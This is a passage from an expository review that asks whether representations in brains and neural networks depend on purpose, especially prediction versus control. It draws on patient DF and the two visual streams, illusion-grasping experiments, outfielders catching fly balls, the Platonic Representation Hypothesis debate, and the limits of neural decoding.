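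They define a goal as a ranking of possible courses of experience or, more precisely, of probability distributions over them. A *telic state* (from the Greek *telos*, "end") is a set of distributions that rank equally. For someone who only wants to walk to the park, every route that gets there belongs to one telic state. If the walker also wants coffee, that state splits into routes that pass a favourite café and routes that don't.

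Changing goals can be difficult for an agent whose states depend on them. In *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024) simulated an agent that takes 30 random steps along a line. Its goal is to end up in a region centred on 2 and avoid one centred on −2, and it can change its policy only by a limited amount at a time. Policies are grouped by this goal into three "telic states": those clearly more likely to reach the good region, those clearly more likely to reach the bad one, and those in between.

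At first the agent could get from its starting policy to the good state in one change. It no longer could when the researchers moved the centre of the good region to 2.5. Their algorithm solved this by adding a fourth telic state that the agent could reach first and then leave for the good state. The agent had to draw this new distinction because its goal had moved, even though it still moved along the line in the same way.

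The proposal defines exactly how purpose determines aspect, but it does not fully replace a general-purpose model. The walker who starts to want coffee can separate the routes that pass the café from the others only if they still know which streets the café is on. Amir and colleagues assume that the agent already has a fixed model of its environment, and set aside how it gets one. Goals then determine which distinctions matter for the present choice, but the model must also contain enough detail for later choices.

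A single task can require several such distinctions in turn. *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it somewhere. The robot needs different evidence to pick out the right cup, correct a bad grip and check that the job is finished. The gripper can close without holding the cup, and the cup can still be dirty after a perfect washing motion. One shared representation could provide all this evidence, but only if it captures whether the cup is slipping or dirty as well as where it is.

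## Do people represent objects differently for judging and for acting?

A person can look at a mug and say how wide it is, or reach out and pick it up. Since the early 1990s, psychologists and neuroscientists have argued about whether the brain uses one representation of the mug's size and position for both tasks or a separate one for each. Most of their experiments test whether purpose shapes representation in general, rather than comparing prediction with control, because saying how wide a mug is doesn't involve a forecast. Catching a ball comes closer to that comparison, because a fielder might do it either by forecasting where the ball will land or by reacting to how it moves.

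### Two visual pathways

Visual signals travel forwards from the cortex at the back of the head along two main routes. The ventral stream runs to the lower part of the temporal lobe, and the dorsal stream runs higher up, to the back of the parietal lobe. In 1992 Melvyn Goodale and David Milner proposed that the ventral stream lets us recognise, remember and consciously see objects, while the dorsal stream guides our movements as we make them.

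Like Millikan's theory, the proposal starts from what uses a representation. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* (Milner, 2017) defines the streams largely by the "consumers" of their outputs. The dorsal stream has direct links to structures that control the eyes and limbs. The ventral stream has few or no such links and connects with regions involved in memory, emotion and social behaviour.

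If each stream represents what the processes that use it need, the two should represent size differently. Knowing that a mug is twice as wide as the egg cup beside it helps a viewer recognise the mug, and this ratio stays the same wherever the viewer stands. To pick the mug up, the viewer has to open their hand by a certain number of centimetres, whatever the size of the egg cup. Relative and absolute size are different aspects, because you can't work out the mug's width in centimetres from the ratio alone.

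The streams should also use different coordinates for position. Someone who wants to remember where things are on the table might store that the mug is 30 cm to the right of the plate. Someone reaching for the mug needs to know that it is 50 cm to the right of their hand. If the brain also registers that the hand is 20 cm to the left of the plate, it can calculate either figure from the other, so the scene-centred and body-centred coordinates differ only in form.

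### Patient DF

In 1988, carbon monoxide poisoning damaged the brain of a 34-year-old woman whom researchers call DF. She could still see colours and textures, but she could no longer recognise objects by their shape, a condition called visual form agnosia. Later scans showed that the poisoning had destroyed a ventral brain area that responds to the shapes of objects.

Milner, Goodale and their colleagues showed DF a disc with a large slot in it, which they set at different angles. Her reports of the angle bore little or no relation to the actual angle. But when they asked her to put her hand or a card through the slot, she had no difficulty, and her hand began turning the right way as soon as she began to reach. In a later version, she failed when she tried to match the card's angle to the slot's while holding it in place, but then put the same card through the slot accurately.

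DF showed the same pattern with blocks that had equal areas but different widths. When people reach for a block, their finger and thumb open widest about three quarters of the way there, and they open wider for wider blocks. DF's did too. But when she tried to show a block's width with her finger and thumb without reaching for it, the gap between them was unrelated to the actual width.

Damage to the dorsal stream can produce the opposite pattern, called optic ataxia. A patient called RV could easily tell irregular flat shapes apart, but she put her fingers in the wrong places when she picked them up, and they often slipped from her grasp. DF held the same shapes securely but could not tell them apart.

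Neither condition separates judging from acting as cleanly as these results suggest. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014), in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, acknowledge that DF also has damage in her dorsal stream and makes gross errors when she points to things off to one side. Optic ataxia also shows up more often when patients reach for objects at the edge of vision than when they reach for objects straight ahead. Even when a block is straight ahead, DF adjusts her grip to its width somewhat less than healthy people do. But the gap between her grasping and her judging is far larger than in healthy people, and it has persisted over two decades of testing.

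DF's case is good evidence that judging and grasping rely on at least partly different vehicles, since her injury disabled her judging and largely spared her grasping. It is weaker evidence that the vehicles differ in aspect or form, because two vehicles could carry the same content in the same form, like two copies of a map, and DF might have lost one copy.

DF's failures show more about what her remaining copy contains. When asked to post a T-shaped object through a T-shaped hole, she succeeded about half the time, and nearly all her errors were of about 90 degrees. The two strokes of a T meet at a right angle, so we would expect these errors if her dorsal stream registered the direction of one line but not how the two lines fit together. Her grip also stopped matching an object's width if she had to wait two seconds after it disappeared, whereas healthy people can still match it after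 30 seconds. In healthy people, magnetic stimulation of the dorsal stream disrupts both immediate and delayed grasps, but stimulation of the ventral stream disrupts only delayed ones. So the dorsal stream seems to keep fewer aspects of an object, for less time, and to depend on the ventral stream for the rest.

### Does DF rely on touch?

Grasping also differs from judging because the person ends up holding the object. Schenk (2012), in *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF*, suggested that DF uses what she feels to compensate for poor vision. He had her reach for an object she saw in a mirror. Her grip was normal when a real object stood in the matching place behind the mirror, but no longer matched the object's width when her fingers closed on empty air.

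Whitwell, Milner and Goodale reply that reaching for something that isn't there is a pantomime. A healthy person can mime a grasp from a conscious impression of the object, but DF has no such impression. *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia* (Whitwell, Ganel and colleagues, 2015) found that healthy people's grasps also become more like mimed ones when there is nothing to touch.

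The defenders then repeated the mirror experiment, varying the width of the object DF saw but not the width of the one behind the mirror. She could now feel that she had reached something, but not how wide the object she saw was. Her grip still varied with the width of the object she saw. In another test, she picked up each block straight after estimating its width, and her estimates did not improve. Both results are hard to reconcile with the idea that DF learns widths by touch, though people do seem to need some kind of contact to grasp normally.

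### Purpose or coordinates?

Most experiments on DF have a more serious problem, which is that they change two things at once. The judging tasks usually ask how objects relate to each other, while the acting tasks ask where an object is in relation to the hand. Schenk (2006), in *An allocentric rather than perceptual deficit in patient DF*, separated the two. DF and ten healthy women of about her age did four tasks without seeing their hands:

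- Judge which of two dots is closer to a cross.
- Judge which of two dots is closer to their own fingertip.
- Move a finger from its starting point to a dot.
- Look at a dot and a cross, and move a finger as far from its own starting point, in the same direction, as the dot is from the cross.

Schenk's statistics show how far DF was from the average healthy score, measured in standard deviations, the usual spread among the ten women.

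| | Position relative to a cross | Position relative to the hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judging | 24 | 1.8 |
| Pointing | 10 | 0.5 |

DF failed both tasks that used the cross and did roughly normally on both that used her hand. Her difficulty therefore depended on the coordinates a task used rather than on whether she was judging or acting. This argument depends on counting the 1.8 as normal, and although that figure is close to the usual cut-off for calling a patient impaired, it is far smaller than the 24.

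The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Milner accepts that combining three or more locations requires the ventral stream, even when the result guides a movement. For example, DF could not adjust her grip to a transparent disc with three finger holes. The two sides still disagree about whether a ventral injury spares judgements about the hand. If it does, "perception" and "action" are the wrong names for what the two streams do. The streams would still represent objects in different forms, but judging and acting could each use either form.

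### Grasping discs in the Ebbinghaus illusion

Experiments on healthy people test the prediction that judging uses relative size and grasping uses absolute size. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc surrounded by small circles looks bigger than an identical disc surrounded by large ones. If the prediction is right, the circles should affect how big people say the disc is but not how far they open their fingers to grasp it.

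In 1995 Salvatore Aglioti, Joseph DeSouza and Goodale put two discs side by side, one in each kind of ring. People picked up one disc if the two looked the same size and the other if they looked different, so their choice of disc showed their judgement. *How prism adaptation reveals the distinct use of size and positions* points out that the illusion affected grip about 65% as much as it affected judgement. Many later authors nevertheless cite the result as showing that grasping is immune to the illusion.

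Volker Franz and colleagues argued that the remaining gap between the illusion's effects on judgement and grip came from the design of the experiments. People judged by comparing two discs in opposite surroundings, but they grasped one disc at a time. If direct comparison exaggerates the illusion by a little over half, a measured effect of 100 on judgement would reflect a true effect of 65, equal to the effect on grip. When experimenters changed the judging task, the effect on judgement shrank to about the size of the effect on grip.

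In 2016 Karl Kopiske and colleagues repeated the comparison in several laboratories. *Modal and amodal cognition*, a review, cites their study as evidence that the illusion affects grasping and judging to a similar degree. The review also questions reports from several studies that grasping, unlike judging, breaks Weber's law, under which the smallest change people notice grows with the size of the object. A reanalysis that corrected for methodological problems found that grasping follows the law too.

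Defenders of the two streams have not conceded. Whitwell, Garach and colleagues (2023), in *Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion*, report that the illusion has very little effect on grip. They tracked people's eyes to test whether this is because people about to grasp a disc look at it and ignore the circles, and concluded that it isn't. People may also treat the circles as obstacles and move their fingers to avoid them, which could change their grip regardless of how big the disc looks. *A double dissociation between action and perception in bimanual grasping* avoided this problem by using the Wundt–Jastrow illusion, which needs no background picture, and found that two-handed grasps resisted it.

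The two sides disagree about the measurements as well as what they mean. In *Why some size illusions affect grip aperture*, Smeets, Kleijn and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation that could make both sets of results correct. To grasp a disc, a person needs to know where to put the finger and thumb. The physical distance between those positions is the disc's size, but the brain might estimate size and position separately and get inconsistent answers. Smeets and colleagues used an illusion that changed people's judgements of size by about 10% and found no effect on their grasping. They argue that the Ebbinghaus illusion, unlike most size illusions, also shifts where the edges seem to be, so it affects grasping too.

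This seems the most promising account, because it explains why different illusions give different results. It implies a difference in aspect, since judgements of size use size and grasps use positions. But the difference may come from the question asked rather than the purpose. Someone judging whether a disc's edge lines up with a mark on the table needs the same information about position as someone about to pick the disc up. *A Common Representation of Spatial Features Drives Action and Perception*, which reports an experiment where people grasped and judged in the same trial, also argues that the two share a representation.

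### Running to catch a fly ball

A baseball outfielder has a few seconds to reach a ball hit high into the air. One theory is that the fielder uses the start of the flight to predict where the ball will land, runs there and waits. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman proposed a rule that requires no prediction.

Imagine a vertical pane of glass one metre in front of the fielder's eyes. The height of the ball's image on the glass, in metres above eye level, is

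(height of the ball) / (horizontal distance to the ball)

which is the tangent of the angle at which the fielder looks up. Optical acceleration is the rate at which the climb of this image speeds up or slows down.

Suppose a ball leaves the bat at eye level, rising at 20 metres per second and travelling towards the fielder at 15. If gravity is 10 metres per second squared and there is no air resistance, its height after *t* seconds is 5*t*(4 − *t*). It comes down after 4 seconds, 60 metres away. A fielder who stands still sees this:

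| Fielder's distance from the bat | Image after 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | The image's climb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 m (ball lands in front) | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Slows down |
| 60 m (ball lands here) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | Stays steady |
| 50 m (ball lands behind) | 0.43 | 1.00 | 3.00 | Speeds up |

The rule is to run forwards if the image's climb slows down and backwards if it speeds up, to keep the climb steady. For the fielder at 70 metres, the image starts climbing at 20/70, or about 0.29, metres per second. Running forwards at a steady 2.5 metres per second keeps the image climbing at its initial rate, and after 4 seconds the fielder has covered 10 metres and reached the ball.

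This works because it puts the fielder where the ball is when the ball comes back down to eye level. The ball's height is then zero, so if the fielder were even a metre away, the image would be at zero too. But the image has been climbing steadily for the whole flight, so it can't be at zero, and the distance must therefore be zero. This argument doesn't depend on gravity or the shape of the ball's path, so it also covers a ball slowed by the air, provided the fielder can run fast enough.

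Like the Watt governor, this rule works through feedback. The fielder has to detect whether the image is speeding up or slowing down, but not how fast the ball is going or where it will land. The fielder needs a second rule for sideways movement when the ball isn't coming straight at them. McLeod, Reed and Dienes simulated a fielder who follows rules of this kind, and the simulated fielder's path was indistinguishable from those of real fielders.

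### Testing the rule in virtual reality

A fielder who predicts the landing point may run much the same path as one who follows the cancelling rule, so a matching path does not prove that a fielder uses the rule. Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren therefore tested 12 college baseball and softball players with virtual balls, some of which followed physically impossible paths. Brown University (2010) reports that the players ran as the cancelling rule predicts. Their movements did not fit the theory that fielders calculate a trajectory from a mental model of physics, or the theory that they run so that the ball's image seems to move in a straight line. Warren concluded that fielders "don't have to do a lot of heavy computation" to find the landing point.

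People are also bad at describing how balls move. In experiments by Hecht and Bertamini (2000), up to half the participants believed that a ball keeps accelerating after it leaves the thrower's hand. Shaffer and McBeath (2005), in *Naive beliefs in baseball*, found that people think a fly ball peaks much later than it does, however much baseball they have played. The participants' answers match the moment when they are looking up most steeply. In the example of the fielder at 60 metres, the ball starts falling after 2 seconds, but the fielder's gaze keeps rising until the catch.

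Fielders' mistaken reports about a ball's flight are better evidence about what people use for judging than about what they use for running. DF couldn't report widths that her hand used accurately, so fielders may also have an accurate model of the flight that guides their running but not their reports.

Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, give another reason for caution. They simulated a fielder that does have a predictive model of the ball. It sees the ball less clearly away from the centre of its vision, and runs more slowly backwards than forwards. Before each step, it plans the whole run afresh, aiming to end up near the ball with little uncertainty and little effort.

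In the first simulation, the ball flew 15 metres in 3 seconds and landed about 6 metres from where the simulated fielder had stood. As the fielder ran, the ball's image climbed steadily, as the cancelling rule requires, even though nobody had programmed in that rule. The fielder also kept the ball's bearing constant to within 5 degrees, as one rule that other researchers have proposed for sideways movement requires. Behaviour that fits the rules therefore doesn't show that a fielder lacks a predictive model. Anderson similarly argued, about mental images, that very different internal processes can produce the same behaviour.

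The rule and the model predict different behavior when the ball is too far away for a fielder to reach while watching it. In that case, the simulated fielder turned its back, sprinted, and looked for the ball again near the end, and none of the rules described its run. Willie Mays made a famous catch in the 1954 World Series after turning away from the ball and running toward the fence. Such a catch is hard to make using a rule that requires a view of the ball, though fielders rarely try it.

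Belousov and colleagues show what an ideal fielder would do, but this doesn't establish what a real fielder represents. After years of practice, a player might have the rule and no model, just as the agent that has learned to always push the door no longer needs to know whether it is open.

A newer experiment supports prediction more directly. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, made gravity in a virtual scene 10% stronger or weaker than on Earth. If fielders rely partly on their experience of normal gravity, stronger gravity should make them think the ball will stay up longer than it does. The 11 people whose data they analysed ran as if they thought this. Under stronger gravity, their paths bent further away from the ball, whereas the cancelling rule would have taken them towards it. Adding more adjustable settings to the rule didn't improve its fit.

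In the predictive model that fitted best, people gave normal gravity a weight of only 19% and took the rest from what they saw. When gravity is 10% stronger than normal, this weighting produces an error of less than 2% in the estimate of remaining flight time. The model also updates its forecast throughout the flight. Aguado and López-Moliner say that at normal gravity its predictions are nearly indistinguishable from those of the cancelling rule, which would explain why Fink and colleagues found support for the rule.

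But the task may have encouraged prediction, because the ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight. People had to head for where they thought it would land and press a button when they thought it had arrived. Bosco, Delle Monache and Lacquaniti (2012), in *Catching What We Can't See*, had already found that people rely mostly on prediction when intercepting a hidden ball. People may use the rule while they can see the ball and prediction when they can't.

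People may also use different information about a ball's flight when judging whether they could catch it than when running to catch it. *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (Postma, Smith and colleagues, 2017) found that people don't use optical acceleration to judge whether they could catch a ball, even though it may guide their running. This makes sense because the ball's image speeds up whether the ball will land 5 metres or 50 metres behind the fielder. The fielder should run backwards in both cases but can catch only the nearer ball.

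### Experiments that could decide

Schenk's design is the best starting point because it varies purpose and information separately. Researchers could do the same with an illusion that changes apparent size but not apparent position. People would judge a disc's size, judge where its edges are, pick it up by its edges, and open their fingers to match its size. If the illusion affected both size tasks and neither position task, the information a task needs would determine which aspect of the disc people use, whether they are judging or acting. If it affected both judgements and neither movement, the purpose view would have much better support.

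These results don't settle whether the dorsal signal describes the object or directs the hand. When DF reaches for a block, the signal could mean "this is 5 cm wide" or "open the hand this far", or both, as in a pushmi-pullyu representation. Reversed tongs, which open when the hand closes, would distinguish describing from directing. Activity in the grasping area would look descriptive if it followed the block's width with both ordinary and reversed tongs, and directive if it followed what the hand had to do.

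An experimenter could change the gravity acting on fly balls without warning, keep each ball in view until the catch, and ask fielders for no forecasts while they practise catching. The cancelling rule works under any gravity, so fielders who use it should do about as well on the first ball as on the fiftieth. Fielders who use a model should start badly and improve. The experimenter could then ask the same people to stand still and point to where other balls will land. If practice at catching had changed their forecasts to suit the new gravity, that would be good evidence that one model serves both prediction and control.

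## Do networks trained for different purposes end up alike?

Researchers can record every internal state of a trained network, so they can check whether networks trained for different jobs end up with similar representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that they increasingly do. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In the paper's version, photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and as networks improve, they approach the same statistical model of the world behind them. Huh and colleagues think this happens whatever data a network learns from and whatever its objective (the score that training improves). This claim is stronger than the view that one model *can* serve every purpose, because it predicts that networks with different purposes will arrive at that model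 separately.

Some of the evidence comes from joining networks. Lenc and Vedaldi connected the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another through a simple learned link. A network trained on pictures of objects still worked well when joined to one trained on pictures of places. The early layers were more interchangeable than the later ones, which are more specific to each network's task.

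### Comparing two networks

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. Researchers compare networks by which inputs each one places close together, rather than by the numbers themselves, because each network's axes are arbitrary. Suppose two networks each give five pictures a position on a line (real networks use hundreds or thousands of dimensions).

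| | Cat | Dog | Horse | Bus | Lorry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

In network A, the horse's two nearest neighbours are the dog and the cat. In network B they are the bus and the lorry, perhaps because B learned about transport. The other four pictures have the same two neighbours in both networks. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of each picture's neighbours that the two networks have in common, here (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1)/5, or 0.8. Two unrelated networks would score 0.5 on average, because each picture's two neighbours come from only four candidates.

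This score ignores distance. If network A moved the bus to 100 and the lorry to 101, every picture would keep the same neighbours. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is stricter because it compares how similar each network makes every pair of inputs, including unrelated pairs.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on more tasks were more like one another. They also compared vision networks with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched a vision network's neighbours among the pictures. The highest score was 0.16, meaning the two networks shared, on average, between one and two of each item's ten nearest neighbours. That is far above the 0.01 expected by chance for any one pair of layers, but far below 1, the score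 for identical neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues describe three pressures towards convergence. The first is the number of tasks, since each additional task rules out some representations that would have been good enough for the others. The second is capacity. Large networks are more likely than small ones to find the best representation, and small networks that miss it may learn different poor ones. The third is a bias towards simplicity. A large network could fit its data in many ways, but training tends to find simple ones, which narrows the range of representations it is likely to learn.

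They also prove a convergence result for an idealised world. Suppose training teaches a network to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. The best solution makes the similarity of observations *a* and *b* equal, apart from a constant, to

log [P(*a* given *b*) / P(*a*)]

If snow appears in 1% of scenes but in 50% of scenes with a sledge, the ratio is 50 and its logarithm is about 3.9. If every picture and every caption identified its scene exactly, snow and sledges would occur together equally often in both, so a vision network and a language network would learn the same similarities. Real captions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions gave higher similarity scores. Both networks in the proof have the same kind of objective, so the proof covers differences in data but not in purpose.

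The argument about tasks also applies only to networks that perform many tasks. Huh and colleagues concede that a system that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane might have very little in common, and that a special purpose may allow efficient shortcuts. They add that robotics has not yet shown the same convergence. The networks in their main comparisons learned to classify images, reconstruct them, match them with text or predict words, and none had to control anything.

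### How much of the agreement was an artefact

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can look more alike simply because they are larger. A wide network represents each input with many numbers. When these outnumber the inputs in the sample, chance patterns give even unrelated networks a positive CKA score. In the comparison of vision and language, some networks used eight times as many numbers per input as there were inputs. Depth also causes a problem because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers give 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances to get a high score by chance.

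To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures many times and recalculated the best match each time. They then set the zero point at a score that shuffled data would exceed only about 5% of the time. If that threshold is 0.2, a raw score of 0.3 becomes (0.3 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.125.

The correction reduced the correlation between CKA scores and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for nearest-neighbour scores stayed near 0.85. As networks became more capable, they increasingly had the same inputs as neighbours, but the distances between those neighbours did not become more alike. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

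*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison changed two things at once, because the nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores distance, while CKA is global and depends on it. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distance. For each network, it links all the inputs into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, then counts the links that the two networks' trees share. In the example above, both trees run from cat to dog to horse to bus to lorry, so the networks score 1 on this measure and 0.8 on nearest neighbours.

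With the same correction for size, all 204 pairs of vision and language networks agreed more than expected by chance on both measures, and agreement generally rose with capability. Requiring distances to match weakened the agreement. When a 10% mismatch in distance reduced a shared link's weight by about 9%, the networks kept 83% of their tree score. When the same mismatch reduced the weight by 61%, they kept 35%. Stricter rules are bound to lower the scores, but they also flattened the rise in agreement with capability.

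This makes distance look more important than scale, but the tree is less global than its name suggests because it always links each input to its nearest neighbour. At least half its links are therefore local, which may partly explain the correlation of 0.968 between the two measures. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what networks are converging to.

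### Same output, different insides

Networks can also do the same thing while differing greatly inside. Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied small networks that each draw a single picture by computing every pixel's colour from its coordinates. One network, which evolved as people repeatedly chose images they liked, draws a skull. Its internal states reflect the skull's symmetry, as do the effects of changing its weights. Networks given ordinary training to draw the same skull usually ended up with two unrelated but tangled pathways for its two sides.

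The difference can matter when something changes. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains that two representations can match on everything observed and still imply different effects of an intervention. But both networks were meant to draw the same skull, so their present purpose can't explain why they differ inside. Their histories did differ, since people had selected the evolved network's ancestors for other pictures. The result fits Anderson's argument that different internal processes can produce the same behaviour, and it counts against the expectation that good performance alone makes networks alike.

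Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the positions of planets. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet. A network that had learned Newton's laws should have learned this easily, but the forces it predicted implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

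Prediction doesn't require the force law, since Johannes Kepler predicted orbits by fitting ellipses before Isaac Newton explained them. But *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) shows that we can't conclude from this that a network built for prediction won't learn the law. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated starting codes, so their network had to learn which bins were close together. It learned this poorly, and without an accurate map of space it could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

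Liu and colleagues gave transformers continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. Networks that could use a long record of past positions fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, while those limited to the most recent positions represented forces. This makes sense because a network with only the last two positions can predict the next one by repeating the last step and bending it towards the sun, which requires the force. All these networks were trained for the same purpose, so the difference came from their design.

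A result from the board game Othello gives the purpose view more support. Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained to predict moves tended to group different boards together when the same moves were legal next. The legal moves are all a network needs for the next prediction, though it needs more to predict the rest of the game.

### Changing only the objective

*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) is the most direct test so far. Pendharkar trained identical encoders, the part of a network that turns an image into a representation, on tiny images with a predictably changing background. A patch in one corner changed at random between two settings at each step. In one version, an agent earned a reward if its action matched the current setting, while in another the setting had no effect on reward. After training, Pendharkar tested how often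 a simple classifier could identify the setting from the representation. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Training objective | Setting determines reward | Setting is irrelevant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict the network's own next internal state | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| The same, with information about reward | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Reconstruct the image | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Classify the setting | 1.00 | 1.00 |

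The prediction network dropped the present setting, the one fact a controller would need, because it doesn't help predict the next setting. The same was true of the door's position in the earlier example. Information about reward made the network keep the setting only when it mattered. Providing rewards for 2% of the steps raised accuracy to 0.77, and providing them for 5% raised it to 1.00.

Enlarging the representation from 16 numbers to 1,024 raised the prediction network's accuracy only from 0.51 to 0.56. Spare capacity makes a shared representation possible, as it did for the forecaster and the alarm, but Pendharkar's result shows that training may still not produce one.

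The experiment was limited to small artificial worlds and three training runs per condition, and the rewarded network learned from random actions and never had to control anything. The prediction objective was also an unusual kind of forecasting, because the network predicted its own internal states and could make that easier by leaving information out of them. A version that was given the agent's actions still scored 0.51 on settings that those actions switched, which a network forecasting the whole scene would need to track. Training on reconstruction preserved everything, so another way of training a forecaster might have preserved the reward-relevant setting too.

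Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, also held the task fixed. They trained two networks, with the same architecture up to the output layer, to find the goal in the same maze. One learned the value of each action and gave similar representations to places that were equivalent by the maze's symmetry. The other learned directly which action to take and gave similar representations to places with the same best action. These groupings were different, since only 5% of the pairs of places that shared a best action were also equivalent by symmetry.

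The networks had also collected their data differently, so Halvagal and colleagues trained a third network that learned values but collected data the way the action-learning network did. It still grouped places by symmetry, which suggests that the objective caused the difference. But both objectives serve control, and both networks solved the maze, so this is another case in which two methods of control favour different representations.

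### What a fair comparison needs

Most comparisons change several things along with the objective. Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision networks on 23 sets of images. They found that how consistent a network's similarities to other networks stayed across the sets depended more on its objective than on its architecture or size. But only the networks trained to match images with text had learned from the largest collections, and all the networks trained on one particular large set of labelled photographs were classifiers. Some of the apparent effect of the objective could therefore come from the training data.

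Shared data can also hide the effect of purpose. Two networks that learn from the same photographs may resemble each other because of the subjects photographers choose. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that shared tastes among researchers, and hardware that favours certain designs, could also make networks more alike. Their before-and-after comparison doesn't separate purpose from data either. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, became less like language models after further training to classify images, but its training data changed along with its objective. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) offers a better comparison, using 35 vision networks that all learned from the same image collection but differ in architecture and objective.

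The question remains open for prediction and control. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the extension of the hypothesis to models that predict the effects of actions as largely unexplored. A good experiment would be to train many copies of one network on the same recordings from one environment, some to forecast observations, some to classify scenes and some to choose actions. Copies with the same objective also differ, because they start from different random weights, so researchers would need to check whether copies with different objectives differ more. They could then repeat the experiment with larger networks and more tasks per network. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that the extra difference will shrink, while the purpose view predicts that some of it will remain.

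The result would depend partly on the measure. Suppose two networks represent Pendharkar's background identically, but only the first represents the patch. If the patch changes distances very little, both networks will have the same nearest neighbours and score 1, although a controller using the first could always earn the reward and a controller using the second could only guess. If the patch changes distances a lot, neighbours in the first network will all share a patch setting while those in the second will be mixed, and the score will fall to about 0.5. The score reflects how much a fact changes distances, which may have little to do with how much the fact matters.

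Choosing a measure therefore means deciding which differences to count. Huh and colleagues preferred nearest neighbours to CKA partly because the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not be important. Ignoring such details is reasonable when comparing general-purpose networks, but it could hide the distinction that a particular controller needs. To find out whether a forecaster's representation would suit a controller, researchers should also test whether the controller can earn as much reward with it as with its own.

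## What purpose tells someone trying to read a representation

If a controller could earn full reward using a forecaster's representation, that representation would contain what the controller needs, but the forecaster itself might not use that information. The same problem arises when researchers try to work out what a state in a brain or a network represents, because they can often extract information that the system never uses.

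A thermostat's plastic case swells slightly as the room warms. Someone with a fine enough gauge could work out the temperature from the case's width, perhaps more precisely than from the sensor. But the width has no effect on the switch that runs the furnace, so the thermostat does not use it as a representation of temperature.

### Decoding and its limits

Neuroscientists often look for representations by decoding. They might show people stripes that tilt left or right, scan their brains, and train a classifier on some of the scans to tell which stripes the person saw. If the classifier does better than chance on the remaining scans, the brain activity contains information about tilt. Many researchers then conclude that the activity represents tilt. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false.

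The inference has a sensible basis. Researchers usually choose linear classifiers, which multiply each recorded signal by a fixed weight and add up the results. Neurons do something similar with the signals they receive, so another part of the brain could plausibly read whatever a linear classifier can. A more powerful classifier would not support this conclusion, because it might identify objects from retinal activity only by doing processing that the rest of the visual system normally does.

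Ritchie and colleagues reply that even a linear classifier will use any difference in the recordings, whether or not the brain can use it. Most cells in the visual area MT encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half the cells in the primary visual cortex, V1, are sensitive to motion. Yet when Seymour and colleagues decoded direction from brain scans, they were right 86% of the time using V1 and only 65% using MT. The likely cause is a bias in V1's responses that has little to do with how V1 encodes motion.

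Decoding can also miss a representation. Recordings from single cells show that some areas of the macaque brain strongly represent whose face the monkey is looking at, but researchers could not decode this from scans of the same areas.

Decoded information is more likely to be information the brain uses if it predicts behaviour. Williams and colleagues asked people to classify shapes. They could decode a shape's category from early visual areas whether or not people answered correctly, but from the lateral occipital cortex only when people answered correctly, which suggests that the answers depended on that region. Ritchie and colleagues accept such results as evidence, but warn that information in one area may merely accompany information that the brain uses elsewhere. They recommend using a psychological model to predict behaviour from the structure of the activity. In one such study, people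 categorised an object faster when their brain activity lay further from the classifier's boundary between categories, as a standard theory of decisions predicts.

### From information to use

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, separate four questions that are easy to confuse:

- Does the state carry information about some feature?
- Is that information useful for the system's goals?
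- Is it in a form that another part of the system could use?
- Does another part actually use it?

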